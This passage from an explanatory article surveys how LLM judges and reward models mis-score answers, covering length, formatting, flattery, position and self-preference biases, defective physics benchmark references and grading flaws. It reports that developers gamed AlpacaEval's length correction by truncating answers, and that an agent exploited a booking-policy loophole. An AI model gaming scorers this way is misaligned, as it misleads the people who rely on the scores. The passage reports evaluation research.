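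The correction narrowed the baseline model's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could still explain this gain (p = 0.07). The correction did less for some other models. The range for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 moved from 9.4–23.2% to 21.6–33.8%, so its width only fell from 13.8 to 12.2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2 points. Dubois and colleagues report that the variation relative to the win rates, which the correction also raised, fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining variation may be deserved, because asking for more detail can improve an answer as well as lengthen it.

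The method assumes that users want to compare answers as if they had the same length. If a model's travel plans are longer because they include train times that the baseline omits, the regression may attribute their success to length and remove the credit for it. If the judge penalizes padding, φ could be negative, and the same correction would raise the scores of wordy models.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression also needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, there is no data on how it would perform at equal length, and AlpacaEval does not check for this.

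Developers can also exploit the correction for length. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and of similar length, and cut the rest to a few characters. The regression attributed the losses to length and predicted many wins at equal length. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ, the length coefficient, reduced this to 12.2%. Even without truncation, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by asking for answers of different lengths.

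### Formatting and tone

Soumik also gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 76 percentage points more often than prose. The gap was 68 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 10 for GPT-4o. Requiring the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the gap to 60 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

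It is less clear how much people share this preference. Two people compared 30 of Soumik's pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the true rate for people could be from about 40% to 75%. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models disagreed with most people on only about 15% of pairs that compared a list with prose, so a preference for lists may be less of an error than Soumik's sample suggests.

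Training data are a plausible cause of the bias toward lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork's preference data. When only one answer used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, yet the scorers they tested preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. One reason could be that a reward model favors whichever answer gets the higher reward, however small the difference. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.64. A reward model that learned this difference perfectly would favor the list every time if the answers were otherwise equal.

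Jargon can make an answer sound expert without making it more useful. One rewritten answer in the study replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". Reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on pairs of answers that differed in jargon or in vagueness. The researchers suggest that vague claims escape criticism because they are harder to prove wrong.

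Making an answer look more authoritative can count against it. When Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to the better answer, the 2026 judges changed roughly 30 or more verdicts per 100 beyond chance, mostly against that answer. A careful reader might well have marked it down too, because one of the invented sources quotes Nelson Mandela on the last step in a bird's development.

The same doubt applies to the last column of the table, where every 2026 judge has its highest numbers. One angry rewrite of an answer to a simple sum about two cars begins with a question about whether the sum really has to be spelled out. Many users would prefer a calmer answer. The team did not collect human votes on these pairs, and it acknowledges that the rewriting may also have made answers less clear.

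### Position in a pair

Of these biases, position bias has declined most clearly. In the first column of the table, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than chance would for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 more for GPT-4o, and no more than 6 more for any 2026 judge. Position bias still varies widely among other judges. Across the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, one position's share of wins differed from an even split by 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points.

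The measured position bias also depends on the type of test. Soumik found a bias of at most 4 points in all five judges, including GPT-4o, but used identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie, and allowed ties. Lukassen and colleagues used different answers and required a choice, so an unsure judge still had to pick one.

Nobody has clearly established the cause. One clue is that Clef, a typed decision model built on Qwen3.8-27B, changed 14 verdicts per 100 after a swap, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B. The difference could come from Clef's missing written explanation or from its extra training, and the test can't distinguish between them.

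Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities cancels order bias. A common variant declares a tie when the two verdicts disagree, which is wrong if one answer really is better. In Soumik's test on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive, this variant reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%. Judges that assess images as well as text also react to order, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them more vulnerable to added length.

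### Agreement with the user

To test for flattery, Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. They compared neutral answers with versions that praised the user or agreed more eagerly. People chose the agreeable version about half the time, while the three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

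The researchers suggest that scorers learn this from training data in which people preferred agreeable answers. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the reward models chose agreeable answers about as often as people did.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and Lukassen and colleagues did not test flattery in newer ones. They did test a related social pressure by adding a sentence saying that most people preferred the worse answer. The 2026 LLM judges changed few verdicts, but Clef changed 27 per 100 beyond chance. The LLM judges' result may not mean that they also resist flattery, since the added sentence contained no flattery.

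### Text that resembles a model's writing

*AI is Misled by GenAI* (Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, 2025) tested automated scores for creativity. Seven language models and 30 people completed a version of the Alternative Uses Task, in which participants think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Four automated metrics then scored the originality of the responses. Two were models trained to predict originality scores, and two measured how far each response was in meaning from the object.

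The models' responses scored higher than the human ones by a median Cohen's *d* of 1.46, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.46 puts the average model response above about 93% of human ones. The researchers then reworded the model responses to be less wordy and more human in style while keeping the core ideas. The gap fell to 0.80, which still puts the average model response above about 79% of human ones.

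Rewording therefore removed nearly half of the advantage, although it was meant to leave the ideas unchanged. The rest may reflect better ideas or remaining traces of style. The rewording could also have removed details that made some ideas original, in which case the drop overstates the effect of style. Urban and colleagues also found that the models' responses varied less than the people's, both before and after rewording.

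A reward model may also inherit preferences from the language model it is built on. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten reward models, including the one that grades NoveltyBench. They had each model score every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

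More common words tended to score higher in all ten models for the "best" question, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But positive words are also more common in English, which could explain the results for the two positive questions. After the team controlled for how positive each word was, the effect appeared in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". The "worst" result is the strongest evidence that frequency itself matters, because a preference for positive words can't explain it.

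Christian and colleagues suspect that the original language model's word probabilities influence the reward. If this also happens with longer answers, the grader in a novelty benchmark would give higher scores to familiar answers. Their test doesn't establish that longer answers are affected, because it mostly used single-token answers.

### A judge's own answers

A similar preference for familiar text could lead a judge to favor its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge, and studies in which judges favored models from their own family. But a judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better, for example when a strong model compares its answers with a weak model's.

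Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated these possibilities by using math, multiple-choice and programming questions, whose answers they could check. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers focused on cases where only one of the two answers was correct.

On the MATH500 competition problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer over another, its answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both can be true if the judge's own answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose exactly one answer is correct in each of 100 comparisons, and the judge's answer is correct in 95 of them. If it chooses its own answer in 94 of those 95 cases and in 4 of the other 5, then 94 of those 98 choices are correct,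 or 96%, but it still chooses its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is wrong.

Even an 86% failure rate does not prove that the judge favors itself, because a model that can't solve a problem may not recognize the correct solution, no matter who wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If, for example, the judge chooses its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

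They applied this check to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. On average, the judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B had seemed to favor its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often.

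Some self-preference remained on AlpacaEval prompts, which have no objectively correct answers, with a difference of 12 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 23 points for Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma result, from 324 examples, is weak evidence that NoveltyBench's Gemma-based grader might favor Gemma models, although a reward model may behave differently from an LLM judge. The data come from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which relied on other language models to judge quality, and those models may have their own biases.

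More recent studies also disagree. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same medical answers, which held answer quality constant. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places, but the pattern changed with raw scores instead of ranks. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after accounting for quality and differences between the judges. So self-preference seems to depend on the judge, the task and the measure, and studies that don't control for quality probably exaggerate it.

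A judge's preference for its own answers does not necessarily change a ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models on AlpacaEval. Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged and 45.5% when it judged itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate also rose under Mistral Large, from 19.3% to 28.9%, so part of the increase came from Mistral Large generally favoring the baseline's opponents. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, though the ranking would be less secure among models of more similar quality.

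## Why good answers receive low scores

A biased judge can undervalue a good answer because of its length, tone or author. Many good answers also lose points because the question is flawed, the reference answer is wrong, or the scorer fails to recognize a match. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine 250 questions, drawn from four benchmarks, on which the scorer had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. The model was at fault on only 12. The question or its reference answer was defective on 143, and the scorer had rejected a correct answer on the other 95.

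Physics problems have definite answers, so experts can usually establish who is right. Scores for open-ended answers can go wrong in the same ways and in others. The rubric may leave out a valid approach, the judge may mark down an unfamiliar kind of writing, or the judge may be unable to solve the task.

### Wrong reference answers

A physics question in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, concerns the apparent angles between four stars. It asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for one pair of stars to 1 − cos θ for another. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The reference answer was −√2, which cannot be right. A cosine is never greater than 1, so 1 − cos θ is never negative, and the ratio can't be negative either. According to the reviewer, the algebra in the reference solution was correct, but the final arithmetic contained a slip.

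Other questions have no correct answer. In one, the options for an electron's time of flight are 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds, but the question gives neither a distance nor a speed. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that nobody could determine the time from this information. The reference answer was 33 nanoseconds, so the reply counted as wrong.

Even specialists make mistakes in the solutions they write for problems in their own field. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from experts. They asked models for numerical answers because an LLM judge might make errors in comparing formulas. When they first scored GPT-6 Astra, they marked several of its correct answers wrong. The team consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's.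 The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

Wrong references do the most damage to the scores of strong models. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's references are wrong, a model's own errors are unrelated to them, and a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong reference. If the model answers half the questions correctly, 5% of its answers are wrongly rejected and 50% are rightly rejected, so one rejection in eleven is a mistake. If it answers 95% correctly, 9.5% are wrongly rejected and 5% are rightly rejected, so about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes. The figure of 12 genuine errors in 250 therefore applies to a strong model on these benchmarks, and genuine errors would make up a larger share of a weaker model's rejections.

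The clearest measurement of how defective questions and references affect a score comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the theory of solids and other condensed matter. Ansari and colleagues had experts check every question, including those the model had passed, and found defects in 30. The experts repaired 29 questions or references and dropped one question. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score from the same LLM judge rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs added an assumption missing from the question, which may also have made the question slightly easier.

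### Correct answers that fail to match

A problem in PHYBench, another of the physics benchmarks, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the reference answer was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second, but PHYBench's scorer, which measures how much one formula must change to become the other, gave the answer no credit. On PRISM-Physics, a four-part answer about a diver slowing down in water also scored zero, although the reviewer found it identical to the reference.

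Both of these benchmarks score answers with fixed rules. The other two benchmarks in the audit use an LLM judge, alone or together with rules:

| Benchmark | Scorer | Questions with rejected answers | Defective question or reference | Correct answer not recognized | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Rules | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Rules | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Rules and LLM judge | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
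| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | LLM judge | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

The rule-based scorers failed to recognize a correct answer in 88 of 130 cases, while the scorers with an LLM judge did so in 7 of 120. This difference may exaggerate the advantage of LLM judges, because the benchmarks contain different questions and the reviewers did not count a scorer's mistake if the reference was also wrong. Still, an LLM judge evidently handles equivalent formulas much better. But it offers little protection against a bad reference, since 104 of the 120 cases with an LLM judge involved a defective question or reference.

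LLM judges can also reject good answers for lacking detail. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers, and two of the researchers also rated GPT-4o's answers. The researchers accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge rejected 10.8% of all the answers when the researchers considered them correct, and accepted only 0.9% when the researchers considered them incorrect. The researchers had therefore accepted more than a quarter of the answers that the judge rejected. Some of these answers agreed with the facts but were less specific than the official answer. A lenient reader would accept them, but someone who needed the missing detail might not.

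Graders can also reject a correct number because it is rounded. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report its results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on this benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after corrections to the grading and a move to a less restrictive *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The original grading had rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991.

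The team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard separated the two effects in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The new scaffold alone raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. Grading errors therefore account for 17 of the 53 points gained, or about a third. The team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one because its data were no longer online.

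Part of the problem was how the team set the tolerance for numerical answers. It ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall 95% of the time. This range narrows as the runs agree more closely, so the most reproducible results were graded most strictly. With the usual formula, results of 95.9, 96.1 and 96.3 give a range of about 95.1 to 97.1. But if all three runs produce 96.124991, the range shrinks to that one value, and an answer rounded to 96.12 is rejected.

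The errors were hard to notice when the benchmark was new, because the best agents scored only about 20%. Later agents solved many more tasks, sometimes by a correct method the team had not anticipated.

### Rubrics that leave out a valid approach

A rubric can only list the good answers its author thought of. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. According to Anthropic, this gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the scorer recorded a failure. Whether the scorer was wrong depends on the benchmark's purpose, because an airline testing whether an agent keeps to its policy might object to the loophole.

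Some scorers have penalized answers for following the instructions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that several of its tasks had instructions to reach a stated score but grading that required agents to exceed it. Models that aimed for the stated score lost points and did worse than models that ignored it.

A checklist can also reward coverage over judgment. Suppose a rubric for business advice lists ten considerations and gives one point for mentioning each. An answer that mentions all ten in passing scores 10, even if it never says which of them matters, while an answer that explains why a single consideration settles the question scores 1. This follows from the scoring rule, but no one seems to have measured how often it changes results on real benchmarks.

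One remedy is to let the judge credit approaches that the reference lacks. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exam cases, gives its LLM judges a reference solution and tells them to credit departures from it only if they are legally sound. The judge must then tell sound departures from mistakes, which requires legal knowledge that the reference solution mostly doesn't supply.

### Good answers of an unfamiliar kind

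Stories have no reference solution, so the judge has to rely on its own criteria for a good story. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared human and automated ratings of 200 short stories. Reddit users wrote 100 of them in response to prompts, and five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote 20 each in response to other prompts from the same collection. Neither the human raters nor the judge was told who had written each story.

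The raters were 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people with no connection to a university. They provided 441 evaluations, or about 2.2 per story, and rated eleven dimensions from 1 to 5. The judge was Llama 3.3-70B. It scored each dimension in a separate prompt, so that a high score for fluency, for instance, would not influence the score for originality. These are the average scores on seven of the dimensions:

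| Dimension | People: human stories | People: model stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

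Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge strongly favors stories written by models. The judge's scores differed significantly between the two groups of stories on all eleven dimensions, while people's ratings did so only on authenticity and elaboration.

The result for creativity is less clear than this suggests. The gap is almost the same for people (0.11 points) and the judge (0.10). The judge's gap is statistically significant only because its scores hardly vary; it gave every model-written story a 5. The evidence is better for novelty (0.70 for the judge, 0.15 for people), authenticity and fluency. People also gave the models' stories slightly higher average scores on ten of the eleven dimensions, so the judge's scores mostly exaggerate a difference that people may have noticed too.

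The team also tested whether the judge could rank the human stories. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put every pair of stories in the same order, −1 if they always disagree, and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Tau was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, out of eleven dimensions. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.23 means that the judge and the raters agreed on the order of about six pairs in ten, compared with five by chance.

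The judge's ranking and the human ranking are both imprecise. The judge's average for creativity was 4.90, so at most about 10 of the 100 human stories can have lost a full point, and most of the others must have tied at or near the top. The human averages depend heavily on who happened to read each story. If any two readers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.2, even a perfect judge would reach a tau of about 0.4. A tau of 0.23 would be much less poor compared with that limit, but noise alone can hardly explain the 0.01 for surprise.

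Translation also complicates the comparison between the raters' scores and the judge's. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and they could read every story in Italian or English. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human-written stories and may have smoothed out clumsy sentences. The judge probably scored the English versions, so people may have rated more polished stories than the judge did.

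Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference a self-preference bias, but the judge, Llama 3.3-70B, wrote none of the stories. It may favor text that resembles its own, or it may reward correct grammar and plenty of detail. The second explanation fits their finding that the judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores and unrelated to its surprise scores. In people's ratings, creativity was strongly related to surprise, novelty and originality. The study used only one judge, so others may behave differently.

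The rubric defined usefulness partly as how well the story fits the writing prompt. The judge never received the prompt, so its usefulness scores can't show whether a story followed it.

Experts and judges disagreed more sharply about research questions. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, took published computer-science papers and gave models the earlier work that each had built on. The models proposed five research questions per paper, and the team compared them with the question that the paper had pursued. In 50 cases, two experts and two LLM judges applied the same rubric for how non-obvious the questions were:

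| Rater | Preferred the paper's question | Preferred GPT-5.5's best question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 39 | 7 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 28 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 41 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 26 | 15 |

The setup explains part of the judges' preference for GPT-5.5, which won if any of its five questions scored higher than the paper's single question. If a judge scored six equally good questions at random, one of GPT-5.5's would come first five times out of six (83%), ignoring ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5 in 82% of cases, so this figure alone doesn't show that it favored GPT-5.5. The experts' preference is harder to attribute to the setup, because they chose the paper's question even though GPT-5.5 had five attempts.

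The experts' judgments have weaknesses too. Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed the questions from the papers' text, so the wording was not the human authors' own. The experts were not told where each question came from, but the papers were among the most cited in their fields, so an expert may have recognized some of them.

The experts reported that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too close to the earlier papers, but the rubric had no criterion for this. When asked about it directly, the judges rated the paper's question as less tied to its sources than GPT-5.5's in 41 and 45 of the 50 cases. The judges could therefore detect the weakness, but it had not lowered their scores for non-obviousness.

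Adding the criterion would probably not remove the whole disagreement. The team got Gemini 3.1 Pro to write broader questions by changing the instructions, but the experts still preferred the papers' questions in 31 and 28 of 50 new cases. The judges preferred Gemini's questions in 25 and 20 cases and the papers' in 11 and 19.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge that can't answer a question has little to go on except how convincing each response sounds. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on whether 1,200 model responses were correct, including responses to a new set of finance questions. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the paper, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them good reference answers written by people greatly improved their agreement with the human verdicts and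 reduced their preference for their own answers.

A reference answer helps a judge because comparing two answers is easier than solving a problem. A judge that can solve 60% of the questions and rejects any answer that differs from its own will reject about 40% of the correct answers. If it instead compares answers with references that are right 95% of the time, it will reject only about 5% of them. But if the references are right half the time, it will reject 50%, more than it would without references.

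The source of the reference therefore matters. GPT-4's own solutions worked well as references in the MT-Bench math test because GPT-4 could solve most of those problems. A judge's own solution doesn't help with a problem the judge can't solve.

After Ansari and colleagues replaced the original GPT-4o judge on UGPhysics with a frontier model, 18 of the 22 rejections still came from defective questions or references. A judge that only compares answers with the reference will repeat the reference's mistakes, however capable it is. A strong judge might catch these mistakes if it were free to overrule the reference, but it would then also be more likely to accept a persuasive wrong answer.

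### How to tell a scoring error from a real failure

Someone has to read the lowest-scored answers to find out which of these problems a benchmark has. Anthropic recommends doing this regularly. If a frontier model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than too hard.

Reviewers in the physics audit first checked whether the question was clear and the reference correct, and only then whether the model's answer was right. On CMT-Benchmark and one other benchmark, they also sketched their own approach before reading the reference, so it was less likely to influence them.

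Even so, two expert reviewers who independently classified 196 of the 250 rejections initially disagreed on 56 of them, which a third reviewer then settled. In 34 of the 56, they agreed that the model was not at fault but disagreed about whether the benchmark or the scorer was. In the other 22, only one reviewer blamed the model. The reviewers also had a preliminary review written by AI, which may have made their verdicts more alike.

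Researchers can also test a scorer with answers of known quality. *GPBam* has its judges score each case's reference solution as if a model had written it, along with the reference solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts. The correct reference solution should score near the top, and the other two answers near the bottom. If the correct solution gets a low score, the model under test can't be the cause.

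For a story or a blog post, there may be no fact that settles whether a score is right. A reader can still check whether the judge's explanation accurately describes the answer. Tutone and colleagues made this easier by requiring their judge to justify each score and quote a passage as evidence. If the judge calls a plot predictable but the story has an unexpected ending, the score is suspect.

Reviewing only rejected answers can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 questions, and reviewers find that 30 of its 50 failures involve ambiguous questions. Removing those questions raises its score from 50% to 71%. But some of the questions it passed may be just as ambiguous, and the model may have guessed what the author meant. Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of 202 questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam after reviewing only the rejected answers.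 GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and some of that increase may come from not reviewing the accepted answers.

Reviewers should therefore also read some of the highest-scored answers, because reading the failures can't reveal bad answers that were counted as successes. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* mentions that TauBench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, at one point counted empty responses as successes.

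## How separate scores become an overall verdict and a ranking

A benchmark has to condense thousands of scores into one number per model, so its ranking can be misleading even if the judge scores every answer fairly. If the rubric has several criteria, the judge combines its scores on them into an overall verdict. A program then turns the verdicts into an average or a rating for each model and ranks the models by that number.

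In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined these steps in Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. For each question, a judge compares a model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. The team's prompt lists five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge compares the answers on each criterion, considers how much each criterion should count for that question, and then gives an overall verdict. All six judgments use the same five labels, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better".

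### From criterion scores to a verdict

If the judge bases its verdict on the five criteria, the criterion scores should predict the verdict. Feuer and colleagues call this property *schematic adherence* and measure it with a regression. They convert the labels to numbers from 1 to 5 and fit the formula

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

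The regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. The result is R², the share of the variation in the verdicts that the formula explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the verdicts from their average)

Suppose a judge gives four verdicts of 1, 3, 3 and 5, and the formula predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The verdicts' squared distances from their average of 3 add up to 8. R² is therefore 1 − 4/8, or 0.5, which means the formula leaves half of the variation in the verdicts unexplained.

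The team also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the criterion scores, which explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more. The last column shows what remained unexplained even then:

| Judge | Explained by weighted sum | Unexplained by flexible formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 46% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 37–38% | 60–61% |
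| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 7–10% | 87–91% |

A figure of 90% means that knowing all five criterion scores barely helps to predict the verdict, not that 90% of the verdicts are wrong.

A judge could get a low R² by following its instructions, which are to weight the criteria differently for different questions. The regression uses one set of weights for all of them. Suppose a judge follows the instructions by basing its verdict only on correctness for half the questions and only on style for the other half, and the two scores are unrelated. The best single formula gives each criterion a weight of one half and explains only 50% of the variation.

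Part of DeepSeek-R1-32B's result also comes from a technical problem. When the team's program could not find a criterion score in the judge's output, it recorded a tie. This happened about 13% to 17% of the time in the two settings with the highest unexplained shares. But replacing 15% of the scores with ties at random would lower a perfect R² only to about 0.85. QwQ-32B also left about 60% unexplained in a setting where fewer than 1% of its scores were missing.

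The remaining explanations are random noise and criteria that the rubric doesn't mention. An unstated criterion may be a bias, such as a preference for long answers, or it may be sensible, such as credit for asking the user a useful question. Running the judge again can help distinguish noise from a stable preference, because only noise changes between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four newer judges ten times each on the same answers, with the randomness setting at zero. On Arena-Hard, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If these judges also departed from their criteria, noise could explain only a small part of those departures.

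Nobody should assume that they do. Feuer and colleagues tested one benchmark, one rubric and four judges, none of which is a current model.

### When five criteria behave like one

The criterion scores were also strongly correlated with each other. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. One criterion's ranking therefore accounts for about 86% of the variation in another's (0.93 squared), so the other criteria add little information.

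This is surprising for completeness and conciseness, because a long answer that covers every detail should gain on the first and lose on the second. If it wins or loses on both, the judge's five scores probably all reflect one overall judgment. The rubric may have contributed, because it states that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

Real differences in quality between models can also raise the correlations. One of the team's model sets ranges from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. OPT-125M's answers will usually be less correct, less complete and worse written than GPT-4's, so a careful human judge's scores for these qualities would also be correlated.

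Teachers have the same problem when they grade essays, and researchers call it the *halo effect*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how correlated the scores on different criteria remained after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the rater's strictness. On one set of English essays, the correlation was 0.19 for the typical judge and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two trained human raters. On a second set, it was 0.37 for the typical judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. The judges were therefore no worse than people by this measure, although Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because an earlier comparison suggested the opposite. High correlations between criteria are weak evidence that a judge does worse than a person, but the five scores still should not count as five separate measurements.

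The correlations also make it harder to attribute the low R² to a judge changing its weights between questions. If the judge in the example used correctness for half the questions and style for the other half, a correlation of 0.93 between the two scores would reduce the unexplained share from 50% to under 4%, because both criteria would nearly always favor the same answer. This argument holds only if the scores for single answers are that strongly correlated, and averages over many answers usually correlate more strongly than single scores do.

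Other evidence also suggests that weights matter less than the criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept a judge's scores on each criterion fixed and changed only how they were combined. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, a more elaborate weighting scheme improved accuracy by just 0.27 percentage points over simple importance weights.

### The choice of grading scale

When a judge gives numerical grades, the average also depends on the scale. Li and colleagues compared three scales, measuring the agreement between people and judges with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 if two raters give identical scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater is consistently more generous.

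Agreement between the average grades from people and from the judges over all items was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The first two are so close that there is little reason to prefer either scale. The order was different on MT-Bench, where agreement was 0.570 on 0–10, 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100, but these figures come from only 25 items. Everyone could give fractional grades, so the differences are not due to a lack of steps on the shorter scale.

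Agreement depended more on the benchmark than on the grading scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement between the average person and the average judge was 0.905 on sentence similarity but only 0.517 on MT-Bench. Agreement among the judges also varied by benchmark. The reliability of their average grade was 0.944 over all items, but 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval, where the human panel still reached 0.899 and 0.930. The overall figure alone would make the judges seem as consistent as people.

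Judges differ in how strictly they grade, even on the same scale. Sunkavalli had twelve judges grade 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with the human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average grades ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. If a benchmark made such a switch without regrading its older entries, newly added models would look worse relative to those already in the table.

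### What an average leaves out

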